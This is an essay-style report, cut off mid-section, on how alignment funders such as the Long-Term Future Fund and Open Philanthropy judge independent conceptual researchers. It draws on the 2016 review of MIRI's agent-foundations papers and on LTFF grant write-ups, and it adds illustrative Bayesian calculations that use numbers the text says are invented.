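# How grantmakers evaluate the progress of independent conceptual alignment researchers

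## Why this research is hard for a funder to judge

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, but conceptual alignment research relies mostly on definitions, arguments and proofs. One branch, agent foundations, looks for a mathematical account of goal-directed agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set out the agenda for this branch. Some conceptual alignment researchers work independently, funded by grants, with no employer or supervisor to judge what they produce. When a grant runs out, the funder has to decide whether the work went well and whether to give the researcher another grant.

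A conceptual alignment researcher might spend a year on the question of what it means for a system to be goal-directed. A central worry about advanced AI is that a system will competently pursue a goal nobody wanted, and a theory of that danger needs some way to tell which systems have goals. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, a chess program plays to win, and a person saves up for a house. Most people would say the person has a goal and hesitate to say the same of the thermostat, but these intuitions don't define goal-directedness.

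*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers one. It compares how well a system does at a task with how well it could have done by using its capabilities in full:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{E[R_{\pi_c^*}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $E[R]$ is the expected score on the task, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\pi_0$ is a baseline that makes no use of its capabilities, and $\pi_c^*$ is behaviour that makes full use of them. If the baseline earns 10 points, full use would earn 50, and the system earns 40, its goal-directedness is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.75. A weak system that does its best has a goal-directedness of 1, even if it solves the task badly.

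A researcher can use this definition to test language models and get numbers, but the numbers can't establish that the definition is right, and there are competing accounts of goal-directedness. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), an observer can explain any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal, so whether it meaningfully has one depends on a reference frame that somebody chose, usually arbitrarily. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from biology, where a living system has goals because it must maintain the conditions of its own existence. On that account, a designer doesn't give a chess program a goal merely by programming it to win.

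A satisfying definition would sort the clear cases the way most people do and help with the unclear ones, for example by supporting a theorem about when a system with goals will resist correction. A researcher could easily spend a year looking for one and produce only a definition that fails in an instructive way. Colleagues might consider that good progress even though an outsider would see no result.

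### Who pays

For years the funder closest to independent researchers was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and projects that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. Its managers mostly evaluated applications part-time, alongside research or other work in the field. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, counted more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. In August 2026 the managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were shutting it down. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, also takes applications from individuals and expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000.

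Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is far larger than the LTFF. Its median AI safety grant in 2022 was $239,000, compared with $19,000 at the LTFF, according to a commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post by the independent researcher John Wentworth. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

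The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expects to give out $20–40 million in 2026. It accepts an independent researcher only with a fiscal sponsor, an organisation with charity status that hosts the project. Some donors also give budgets to regrantors, individuals who choose the grants themselves. *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a platform that planned a first round of roughly $15–25 million, lets donors appoint regrantors, called "direct grantors", who can pay a researcher without waiting for the next round.

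Research stipends for individuals commonly run from three months to a year. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists among the LTFF's grants two six-month alignment stipends, of $15,000 and $70,000, and a three-month stipend of $22,000. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of career transitions and independent research. At that price, the median LTFF grant of 2022 would pay for a little over two months, though the fund's many small payments for computers, travel and course fees lower the median.

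### Three judgements that come apart

A funder considering a renewal has to ask whether the problem matters for the risks from AI, whether the work is correct and good, and whether this person will do more of it. A single impression of how promising the grantee is can hide that the funder has a confident answer to one of these questions and little basis for answering the others.

The LTFF's payout reports, which list its grants and often explain them, contain clear examples of this difficulty. In the 2023 report, fund manager Oliver Habryka explains a $220,000 grant for a year of Alexander Turner's research. Habryka's inside view (his own judgement of whether the research ideas were right) was that Turner kept choosing unpromising directions. He still counted the grants to Turner among the best the LTFF had made in recent years, because the work was good within its direction and had produced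 more insight than he expected from an approach that looked fruitless to him. He gave extra weight to this surprise because he thought a funder should especially encourage work that shows the funder was partly wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning theory, received a $100,000 grant to cover half of a two-year stipend, with MIRI paying the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central agenda and had found nobody who could explain it in a fairly straightforward way. But Habryka had a decent number of positive references for Kosoy, and had a sense from Kosoy's comments in other discussions that Kosoy understood the alignment problem deeply. Habryka said the grant therefore rested on trust in Kosoy and the referees, and told readers not to put much weight on the grant report's guess about what the research would achieve.

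References mattered even for an experimental project. Thomas Larsen, another fund manager, evaluated a team that wanted to look for signs of dishonesty inside AI models, and asked whether success would help with alignment and how likely the team was to succeed. Larsen expected the work to improve monitoring slightly at most and found the team's ideas reasonable but not amazing. Strong references from two researchers, including Wentworth, made Larsen "a lot more excited", and the team got $167,480.

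The value of a reference depends on how well the referee understands the work. Referees, too, can confuse whether a result is correct with whether it is relevant, or with whether the researcher will do more good work. Someone may vouch for a proof without judging its definitions, which may not describe any system that anyone will ever build. And a researcher who had one good idea may not have another. Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of the work directly when it reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, whereas the LTFF, from 2019 on, relied more on its view of the researcher.

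### Why the usual checks are weak

In most sciences a funder can wait for experimental results, but not in agent foundations. Alex Altair, who works in the field, explains in *Agent foundations* (2025) that it uses mathematics to study something in the real world, and that the powerful agents it is about did not exist at the time of writing. Altair spends the working day reading mathematics, thinking hard and trying to prove theorems. An experiment would only satisfy a formal requirement for this work. Altair's model is Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 and, Altair suspects, did not need experiments to do it.

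A commenter on the post who does not work in AI safety argued that people are agents of a sort, and so to some extent are current AI models, which anyone can easily query. The commenter saw little reason to trust a theory of agency about future systems if it explains nothing about people or current models. The comparison with Turing may also be too generous to the field, the commenter added, because computation could be a rare case of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal definition. Another commenter defended the approach by listing ideas that began in pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Szilard's on Maxwell's demon. The first commenter answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later checked them against experiments.

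The point about people and existing models is strong, and gets stronger as the models become more capable. But it doesn't help the funder much, because neither Altair nor the critic names an experiment that would show whether a year of agent foundations research was productive.

Funders could rely on expert opinion instead, but experts are scarce, and the nature of the field makes them scarcer. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth describes a field without a paradigm, in which researchers have to come up with their own framing of the problem and their own tools. Wentworth quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when every writer had to build the subject again from its foundations. Someone who can judge one researcher's agenda may therefore be unable to follow another's, as Habryka was unable to follow Kosoy's.

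Journal publications and citations are less useful for judging this research than they are in other fields. Wentworth publishes mostly on the forum LessWrong, so a funder who counted journal papers would miss most of his work. Formal papers can also mislead readers. Habryka regretted the academic presentation of Turner's theorems on power-seeking AI because it led people to read more into the results than was there. Outsiders can easily recognise a published paper as progress, but they can't see that a researcher has come to understand a problem better until the researcher writes it up, and even then it may look like an opinion.

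The value of conceptual work can also take much longer to become clear than a grant lasts. If a funder had given Turing a one-year grant for 1936, it would have had a paper to look at when the renewal came up, but the first stored-program computer didn't run until 1948.

### The argument about ground truth

Wentworth thinks funding can do harm under these conditions, and wrote in the comments on the 2023 post that no funding at all would be better for alignment than government funding. A commenter objected that even "horrifically inefficient systems" get more done than hobbyists with pure motives, and argued that cancer research would produce far fewer results than it does now if only 300 perfectly coordinated people did it.

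In reply, Wentworth took up the cancer example, imagining that a politician declares war on cancer and funds a lot of new research. Many of the new projects are useless, and the people running them soon outnumber everyone else in the field. Wentworth argues that what spreads in a field depends on the median researcher rather than the best one, so the field's idea of success drifts towards whatever the median researcher can recognise and produce. Funders then award grants according to that idea. Cancer research has still made steady progress because clinical trials provide a "good ground-truth signal" by showing whether a drug works, regardless of what the field thinks of it. Alignment has no such signal, so Wentworth expects the same drift to do more damage there and useful work to be less likely to survive.

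The objection is right that cancer research, though large and wasteful, produces more than 300 people would, but we know this because trials let us measure the results. Alignment has no comparable measure. Still, Wentworth's argument doesn't show that less money would mean better research. Neither side had data on alignment, and the commenter could fairly add that the whole field was smaller than linguistics, so we wouldn't expect money to crowd out good work. Wentworth replied that much depends on how well funders understand the field and can pick out useful projects. In conceptual work, that is a lot to expect of a part-time fund manager.

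### How much a silent year tells

Suppose, then, that a grantee reaches the end of the year with nothing to show. The following numbers are invented. A funder starts out with a 20% chance that the grantee is productive. A productive grantee has nothing visible after a year with probability 0.5, because the work is slow or hard to write up; an unproductive one has nothing visible with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent grantee is productive is

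$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.10}{0.82} \approx 12\%.$$

The year of silence has moved the funder from 20% to 12%, which is not much for a year's money. The same numbers for 100 such grantees look like this:

| | Something visible | Nothing visible | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productive | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Unproductive | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

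Researchers with visible work are much more likely to be productive than those without it. Of the 18 who have something to show, 10 (56%) are productive. A funder who renews only those 18 will have a respectable portfolio but will drop half of the productive researchers. Renewing everyone keeps all 20 productive researchers but also funds 80 who aren't.

This result depends mostly on the 0.5 chance that a productive researcher has nothing to show after a year. In a field where that chance was only one in ten, a silent year would lower the funder's estimate from 20% to under 3%. In the original example, a second silent year lowers the estimate to about 7% if the two years are independent. They probably aren't, since a researcher whose ideas take long to write up will tend to be silent in both, so the funder learns even less from the second year than from the first. To do better, the funder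 has to look at something other than finished output, such as drafts, conversations or the opinion of someone who has followed the work.

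## 2016–2017: Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's papers is the most thorough attempt on public record to grade agent foundations work directly. This report includes it even though MIRI is an organisation with a budget of about $2 million a year, because independent researchers in the field produce the same kind of work and no funder has given theirs as much attention.

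Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. MIRI sent three finished papers, a draft by Vanessa Kosoy and a result it had not yet written up. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each written work. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. The outside reviewers did not see the unwritten result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's research was supposed to make AI safer. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to discuss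 the quality and relevance of the work.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questionnaires. Outside reviewers had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results. The sample answers ranged from a graduate student with a free month to a few people in the field with six months. The advisers had to say whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how much it helped.

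### Logical uncertainty

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that a reasoner could settle in principle but hasn't had time to work out. For example, nobody has computed the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π, and a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the definition of π fixes the digit and so the probability has to be 0 or 1. A reasoner who obeyed the theory would need to know every mathematical truth. With a theory of logical uncertainty, a reasoner could assign reasonable probabilities to such statements before working them out.

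Two of MIRI's papers each solved part of this problem. The paper on coherence gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The paper on delayed feedback gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, for example, it comes to assign the same probability to a late digit being a 5 as to it being a 3. The simple ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible.

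The unwritten result, logical induction, does both. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited sum.

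Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for late digits of π. A trader could sell a share for every digit and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents a share, forever. The reasoner therefore satisfies the criterion only if the price settles near 10 cents, the value that *Logical Induction* (2016) gives for hard-to-predict digits. Prices must also come to respect logical implication, because if one sentence implies another but costs more, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and never lose money.

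### Quality and relevance

Open Philanthropy summarized the reviewers' opinion of the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about programs that reason about their own proofs. A program might have to prove that a new version of itself is safe before installing it, and the new version would have to do the same for its successor. Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Fallenstein and Kumar built a prototype that can handle such a chain up to any length chosen in advance, given strong enough axioms. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

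The paper on delayed feedback did much worse. Neither of its two outside reviewers thought it important, and they disagreed even about matters of fact. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other found gaps in the proofs and thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to derive the results, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. The first reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays, but the second listed nine works on delayed feedback and pointed out that a 2013 theorem already covered some unbounded delays.

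The two outside reviewers of the coherence paper mostly objected to the problem itself, and neither estimated how hard the result was to get. One saw no reason to want the properties that the method guarantees, and both complained that the method would be hopelessly slow. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. He argued that a very slow method counted as progress because the existing ideal methods are not computable at all.

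The advisers compared the reviewed output as a whole to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison is unflattering for a $2 million organisation, but it covers only the five selected results. Open Philanthropy had also declined to review the paper that Soares thought most likely to impress outsiders, because it didn't meet the other selection criteria.

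Open Philanthropy judged the research's relevance separately from its quality. The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be quite valuable. One adviser found the Fallenstein and Kumar paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but still rated it less promising than usual for safety because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than on proving theorems. Soares answered that if a heuristic approximates a method that wouldn't work, the heuristic probably won't work well either.

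Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. A selection effect could also explain the pattern, since people who find a subject unpromising stop thinking about it. But Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and then moved towards machine learning, so he was not especially partial to MIRI's approach.

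A commenter later complained that all four advisers had a machine learning background or favoured machine learning approaches, and named several people outside MIRI who knew its research. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew the research better than Christiano. With so few qualified judges, a funder has to choose between outsiders who may not understand the work and insiders who already believe in it. The LTFF later leaned more towards insiders than Open Philanthropy had, using MIRI staff as referees.

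### MIRI's prediction

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Soares what the reviewers would say. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Work | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Actual reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Delayed feedback | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressed, gaps in proofs |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
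| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |

MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to talk to MIRI than they did. If that was true, the bad reviews said little about progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder gives MIRI a 50% chance of having made real progress, and that a reviewer is unimpressed with probability 0.8 if it has and 0.95 if it hasn't. After one unimpressed review, the chance of progress is

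$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 46\%.$$

An enthusiastic review would raise it to 80%. So on MIRI's account, a funder should give little weight to criticism and much more to praise, a conclusion that favors MIRI.

The results only partly support the prediction. Soares had given the Fallenstein and Kumar paper a 10% chance of a good reception, but reviewers recognised its merit. That paper belonged to automated theorem proving, an established field with its own standards and experts. The papers on logical uncertainty had no established field, and the prediction is more plausible for them. Reviewers could also find mistakes without sharing MIRI's view of what mattered. Soares had said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws. He later conceded that the proof in the delayed-feedback paper was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

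Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a reason to expect lukewarm reviews of good work. In an email that Soares reproduces, he predicted that techniques which end up in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think the idea obvious. He may well be right, but trivial ideas look obvious too, so a funder can't use this argument to tell good ideas from trivial ones.

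MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" but pointed out that the two criticised papers had led directly to logical induction. It suggested that either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone. Soares had regarded the two as a single result, interesting because their methods conflicted, but Open Philanthropy had sent them out as separate papers.

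The argument continued on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, under *MIRI update and fundraising case*. Soares conceded that the results were easy to get once someone was looking for them, and said that the proof in the delayed-feedback paper had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing that there were two separate abilities to formalise and that the obvious methods clashed. One critic, still unconvinced, struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the agenda. If MIRI couldn't convince even them, the critic argued, the more likely explanation was that the research wasn't very good.

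Soares took part of the blame because he had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which failures in AI systems the research would prevent, instead of saying early on that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. A summary Dewey wrote midway through revealed many misunderstandings. These weaken the critic's inference, but they also mean that 100 hours of a well-informed person's time had not been enough to understand the research.

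### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the agent foundations work, and gave $500,000 for one year.

Many of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others were, and had helped other researchers and organisations get started. It might bring more technical people into the field, and some of its staff had begun work on a machine learning agenda. Its senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that. Above all, Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment. If the research was better than it looked, support would be very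 valuable, because MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional funders.

Even with these reasons, Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any amount between zero and $1.5 million a year, and it picked the one it felt would best signal its attitude. The critic on the EA Forum suspected that some other donors had read the write-up as an argument against further growth at MIRI.

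### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey published a personal explanation of these doubts. It discussed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. This includes work on logical uncertainty. Dewey thought the best case for the research was as basic science. On this view, people who don't understand how an AI system ought to reason will make mistakes in designing one, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

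Dewey estimated that a mature version of this research would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or design a real one. Training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of seemed more promising to him. Few AI researchers had become advocates of MIRI's approach, although some of them supported other parts of its work.

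Dewey also gave the best argument against relying on that last point. MIRI's work on decision theory had convinced few professional philosophers, but Dewey was fairly sure it was a major advance, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. Dewey knew of no comparable group for highly reliable agent design.

Soares replied that basic theory had often proved useful, citing Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He said one could expect the same of theory about reasoning under logical uncertainty. Another commenter thought Christiano's alternative, training AI on human reasoning, might look better only because far fewer people had tried to find problems with it. Christiano answered that his proposal was also more concrete and therefore easier to criticise.

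Even at 10%, Dewey wanted somebody to fund the research, because few others would. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether the approach could work, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### One referee and $3.75 million

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says the grant was conditional on MIRI raising an equal amount from other supporters. The critic from the EA Forum had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable, and lost the $1,000 to MIRI.

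The renewal came sooner than planned, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered outstanding. It had found nobody else with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research, and on balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. Another reason for the renewal was unrelated to the quality of the work. Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

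A lone enthusiastic referee would be weak evidence if we only counted votes. Suppose, using the invented numbers from before, that ten equally good referees judge the same work independently. The chance that exactly one is enthusiastic is about 27% if the work represents real progress and 32% if it doesn't, so a lone enthusiast would be a slightly bad sign. A funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast will also tend to find one eventually.

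But the outside reviewers of 2016 never saw logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, and the new referee had both the technical standing and the interest in safety that Open Philanthropy had been missing. Open Philanthropy also concluded only that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One excellent judge can establish that research is worth funding despite a low chance of success, even if most other judges would expect it to fail. The decision was reasonable on those terms, but it depended heavily on one person's review, which the public could not examine.

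In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected that, after two years, it would need a stronger case for the research's relevance, impressive machine learning results or some other new impact before renewing again. In 2019 it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, and gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $7,703,750, its largest grant to MIRI up to then.

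## 2019–2021: The Long-Term Future Fund judges the researcher

The LTFF's managers were volunteers who decided on much smaller sums, and they couldn't study an applicant's work as closely as Open Philanthropy had studied MIRI's. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, estimated in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) that a typical $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate well enough, which is too little time to work through a new mathematical agenda. The managers read some of an applicant's work, but they relied heavily on their impression of how the applicant thought and on the opinions of people they trusted.

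In April 2019, fund manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three researchers who wanted to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Zhu found their research directions promising and reported learning a lot from every conversation with them. Zhu had also co-founded a company with one of the three. Researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the results. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists two similar grants that Zhu recommended. One grantee would report regularly to MIRI researchers, and the other planned to write a paper for them to evaluate. The fund therefore left much of the later judgement to MIRI, whose own papers had mostly failed to impress Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

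Fund managers could still recommend a grant because the applicant's research had changed their thinking. Oliver Habryka recommended $10,000 for Joar Skalse, an Oxford student who had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained AI systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Habryka had kept using the paper's terms, and reading it had made him less confused about whether a Go-playing program could become dangerous if scaled up. But he didn't know exactly what Skalse had contributed to the paper.

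### Alex Turner's three grants

Alex Turner was not fully independent, because he was a PhD student in computer science when the LTFF first supported him. But Habryka wrote up all three of his early grants, so his case shows one manager's opinion of the same researcher over two years. Turner worked on impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI system changes its surroundings. With a good impact measure, a system built to make paperclips might make a few thousand and stop, instead of turning everything within reach into paperclips.

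In April 2019, Habryka thought Turner's work was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had talked to agreed. He recommended a $30,000 grant anyway because he liked how Turner approached research. Turner had reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers there what to study. He had started on open problems long before finishing the usual background reading, and had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka asked that the grant be treated as an endorsement of this process and not of the research direction.

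Habryka would have recommended less money or none based on the process alone, but other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about impact measures. He worried that without their enthusiasm the grant might divert attention from better approaches and spread dubious philosophical assumptions. He didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view, so he mostly deferred to others. The researchers he had consulted disagreed with each other, so he also had to choose whom to defer to, and in effect the support of a few he trusted was enough.

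In January 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund granted Turner a second $30,000 to study when and why AI designs seek power over their environment. It published its reasons that September. Habryka had followed Turner's work closely and was happy with its quality. He was still sceptical of impact measures, but more open to the idea that they might yield insights, and more confident that Turner saw the philosophical problems. Several people had told him that Turner's work had influenced their thinking. Habryka also argued that it is generally more valuable to pursue a promising approach that many people doubt, because somebody else will probably work on the popular ones. This argument applies only if the approach is promising, and people's doubts don't show that it is, since they doubt many bad approaches too.

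The third $30,000 grant appeared in the 2021 report and was for formalising the problem of how an AI system can avoid side effects. Habryka wrote that he hadn't investigated the grant in much more detail and had made no substantial updates since September. Most of his explanation repeats passages from the two earlier reports. He also had references from several researchers who found the work valuable, but if they were the same people who had been enthusiastic in 2019, their praise added little new evidence.

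This was a sensible way to save time on a researcher who kept producing visible work, but it would be riskier with one who produced less. In a question session that the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) held online in December, fund manager Adam Gleave said that renewals tended to face a higher bar than first grants. The fund was willing to pay for projects that would probably fail, but it didn't want to renew a grant that was clearly not working. It is seldom clear that a conceptual research grant isn't working, so the bar may be lower than it sounds.

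### "A sort of tenure"

John Wentworth received his first $30,000 in November 2019, for work on a theory of abstraction. Habryka's two main reasons were strong testimonials from alignment researchers, some of whom had met Wentworth at a MIRI summer programme, and substantive replies from top researchers to Wentworth's posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field.

The second grant, $35,000 in 2021, was for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that the concepts people use are natural enough features of the world that a trained AI model would probably learn similar ones. If it is right, a model might pick up human values without much special effort. Four of the LTFF's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, a fifth gave it a lower one, and the sixth didn't score it.

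Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher who was then a guest manager, wrote up the case. He found the project very exciting on his inside view, but said he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should get "a sort of tenure", so that they feel comfortable pursuing ideas that don't excite anyone else. This is a good argument in a field where nobody knows which approach is right, because managers who only fund what they already find convincing will learn little from their grantees.

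Hubinger's version of tenure was informal, though. The fund promised Wentworth nothing beyond the $35,000, and Hubinger didn't say what would count as a reason to stop. He also applied the argument to David Reber, who got $3,273 to build on a paper by Michael Cohen about AI agents that act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger suspected that the paper's guarantees would break down in deep learning, but he supported Reber partly because Cohen, who had the track record, was excited about working with Reber.

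Hubinger's other argument was that three MIRI researchers were very positive about Wentworth's work: Hubinger himself, Abram Demski, and Scott Garrabrant, who had led the work on logical induction. Hubinger thought MIRI researchers were a good reference class for judging agent foundations. They could follow the details, but they also shared some of Wentworth's assumptions, above all that a mathematical theory of agents would help with alignment.

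Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that such shared assumptions are right, and that the work is useless if they are wrong. If they are right, a given project has a 40% chance of being good, so before anyone reads it the chance that it is useful is 12%. Referees who share the assumptions praise a good project with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.2. Their praise is no evidence about the assumptions themselves. After one of them praises the project, the chance that it is useful is

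$$0.3 \times \frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.3 \times 0.73 \approx 22\%.$$

If three such referees praise it independently, the chance is about 29%, and adding more of them can never raise it above 30%. The first opinion is worth getting because it nearly doubles the chance, but the second and third add much less. To get past 30%, the fund needs praise from someone who doubts the assumptions. By this reasoning, Habryka's grudging change of mind about impact measures is stronger evidence for Turner's direction than another enthusiast's praise would have been.

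The calculation understates the case for Wentworth. The managers who gave the top score weren't all from MIRI, and MIRI researchers often disagreed with each other about what was promising. Still, a well-informed sceptic's opinion of the application would have been useful.

### Doubts about working alone

Gleave, then a PhD student at Berkeley, was more cautious about independent research. He thought most people were more productive in a research organisation, and applied "a fairly high bar" to anyone who wanted to work alone for long. Adam Shimi met that standard in 2021 and received $60,000 for a year to work on formalising goal-directedness, a concept with rival definitions. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but thought that attempts would reveal hidden assumptions and eventually lead to a clearer classification.

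Gleave liked Shimi's review of the literature on goal-directedness, but much of his case for the grant concerned Shimi's situation. Shimi had a PhD in theoretical computer science and so could probably make progress with little oversight. Hubinger, who took no part in the fund's decision, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi also wanted to join an organisation eventually but was having trouble finding a position during the pandemic. Gleave worried most that Shimi's earlier papers had only six citations. He didn't know that area well enough to judge the papers himself, so he relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI.

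The weekly hour gave the fund a source of information that a final report can't replace. A mentor who talks to a researcher every week knows about the failed attempts and can tell whether they failed for good reasons. But the mentor also has a stake in the answer if the fund asks for a reference.

Participants in the December 2020 question session challenged Gleave's preference for organisations. One pointed out that AI safety had far too few jobs for everyone who could do the work, so a rejection was weak evidence about ability. Asya Bergal, another fund manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely accepted the point about jobs. He was happy to fund people for a few years until an organisation could hire them, but would rather help organisations grow than have a large fraction of the field work alone indefinitely. The critic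 answered that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no mentors in AI safety. This shows that people can succeed without mentors, but we don't know how many others tried and failed. Gleave had no figures for his view either. Some of his colleagues worried more about bad incentives in academia, so an applicant's chances could depend on which manager took up the application.

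Daniel Eth, another guest manager, spelled out similar concerns when he approved a third grant to Tegan McCaslin, of $80,401. McCaslin worked on AI forecasting rather than conceptual alignment research, but the dangers Eth described apply at least as much to a theorist working alone:

- The research may lose touch with the actual concerns of the field and so have negligible value. Eth considered this the largest danger, and saw no sign of it in McCaslin's work.
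- The researcher may get too little feedback, both on particular projects and on their skills.
- Good work may get less attention than it deserves, because no organisation or network passes it around.

Eth suggested that McCaslin share unfinished work more widely, such as on the EA Forum, to get more feedback and attention. The fund had examined McCaslin's output more closely with each grant, the opposite of what happened with Turner. For the first grant, in April 2019, Habryka read only a little and said he would want to read much more before supporting further solo research. For the second, he had testimonials and promising early drafts. By the third, Eth had read a report comparing the brains of birds and primates and skimmed a draft comparing biological evolution with deep learning. He thought both addressed important questions that academics neglected, and that both relied on very few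 data points.

### Researchers who publish little

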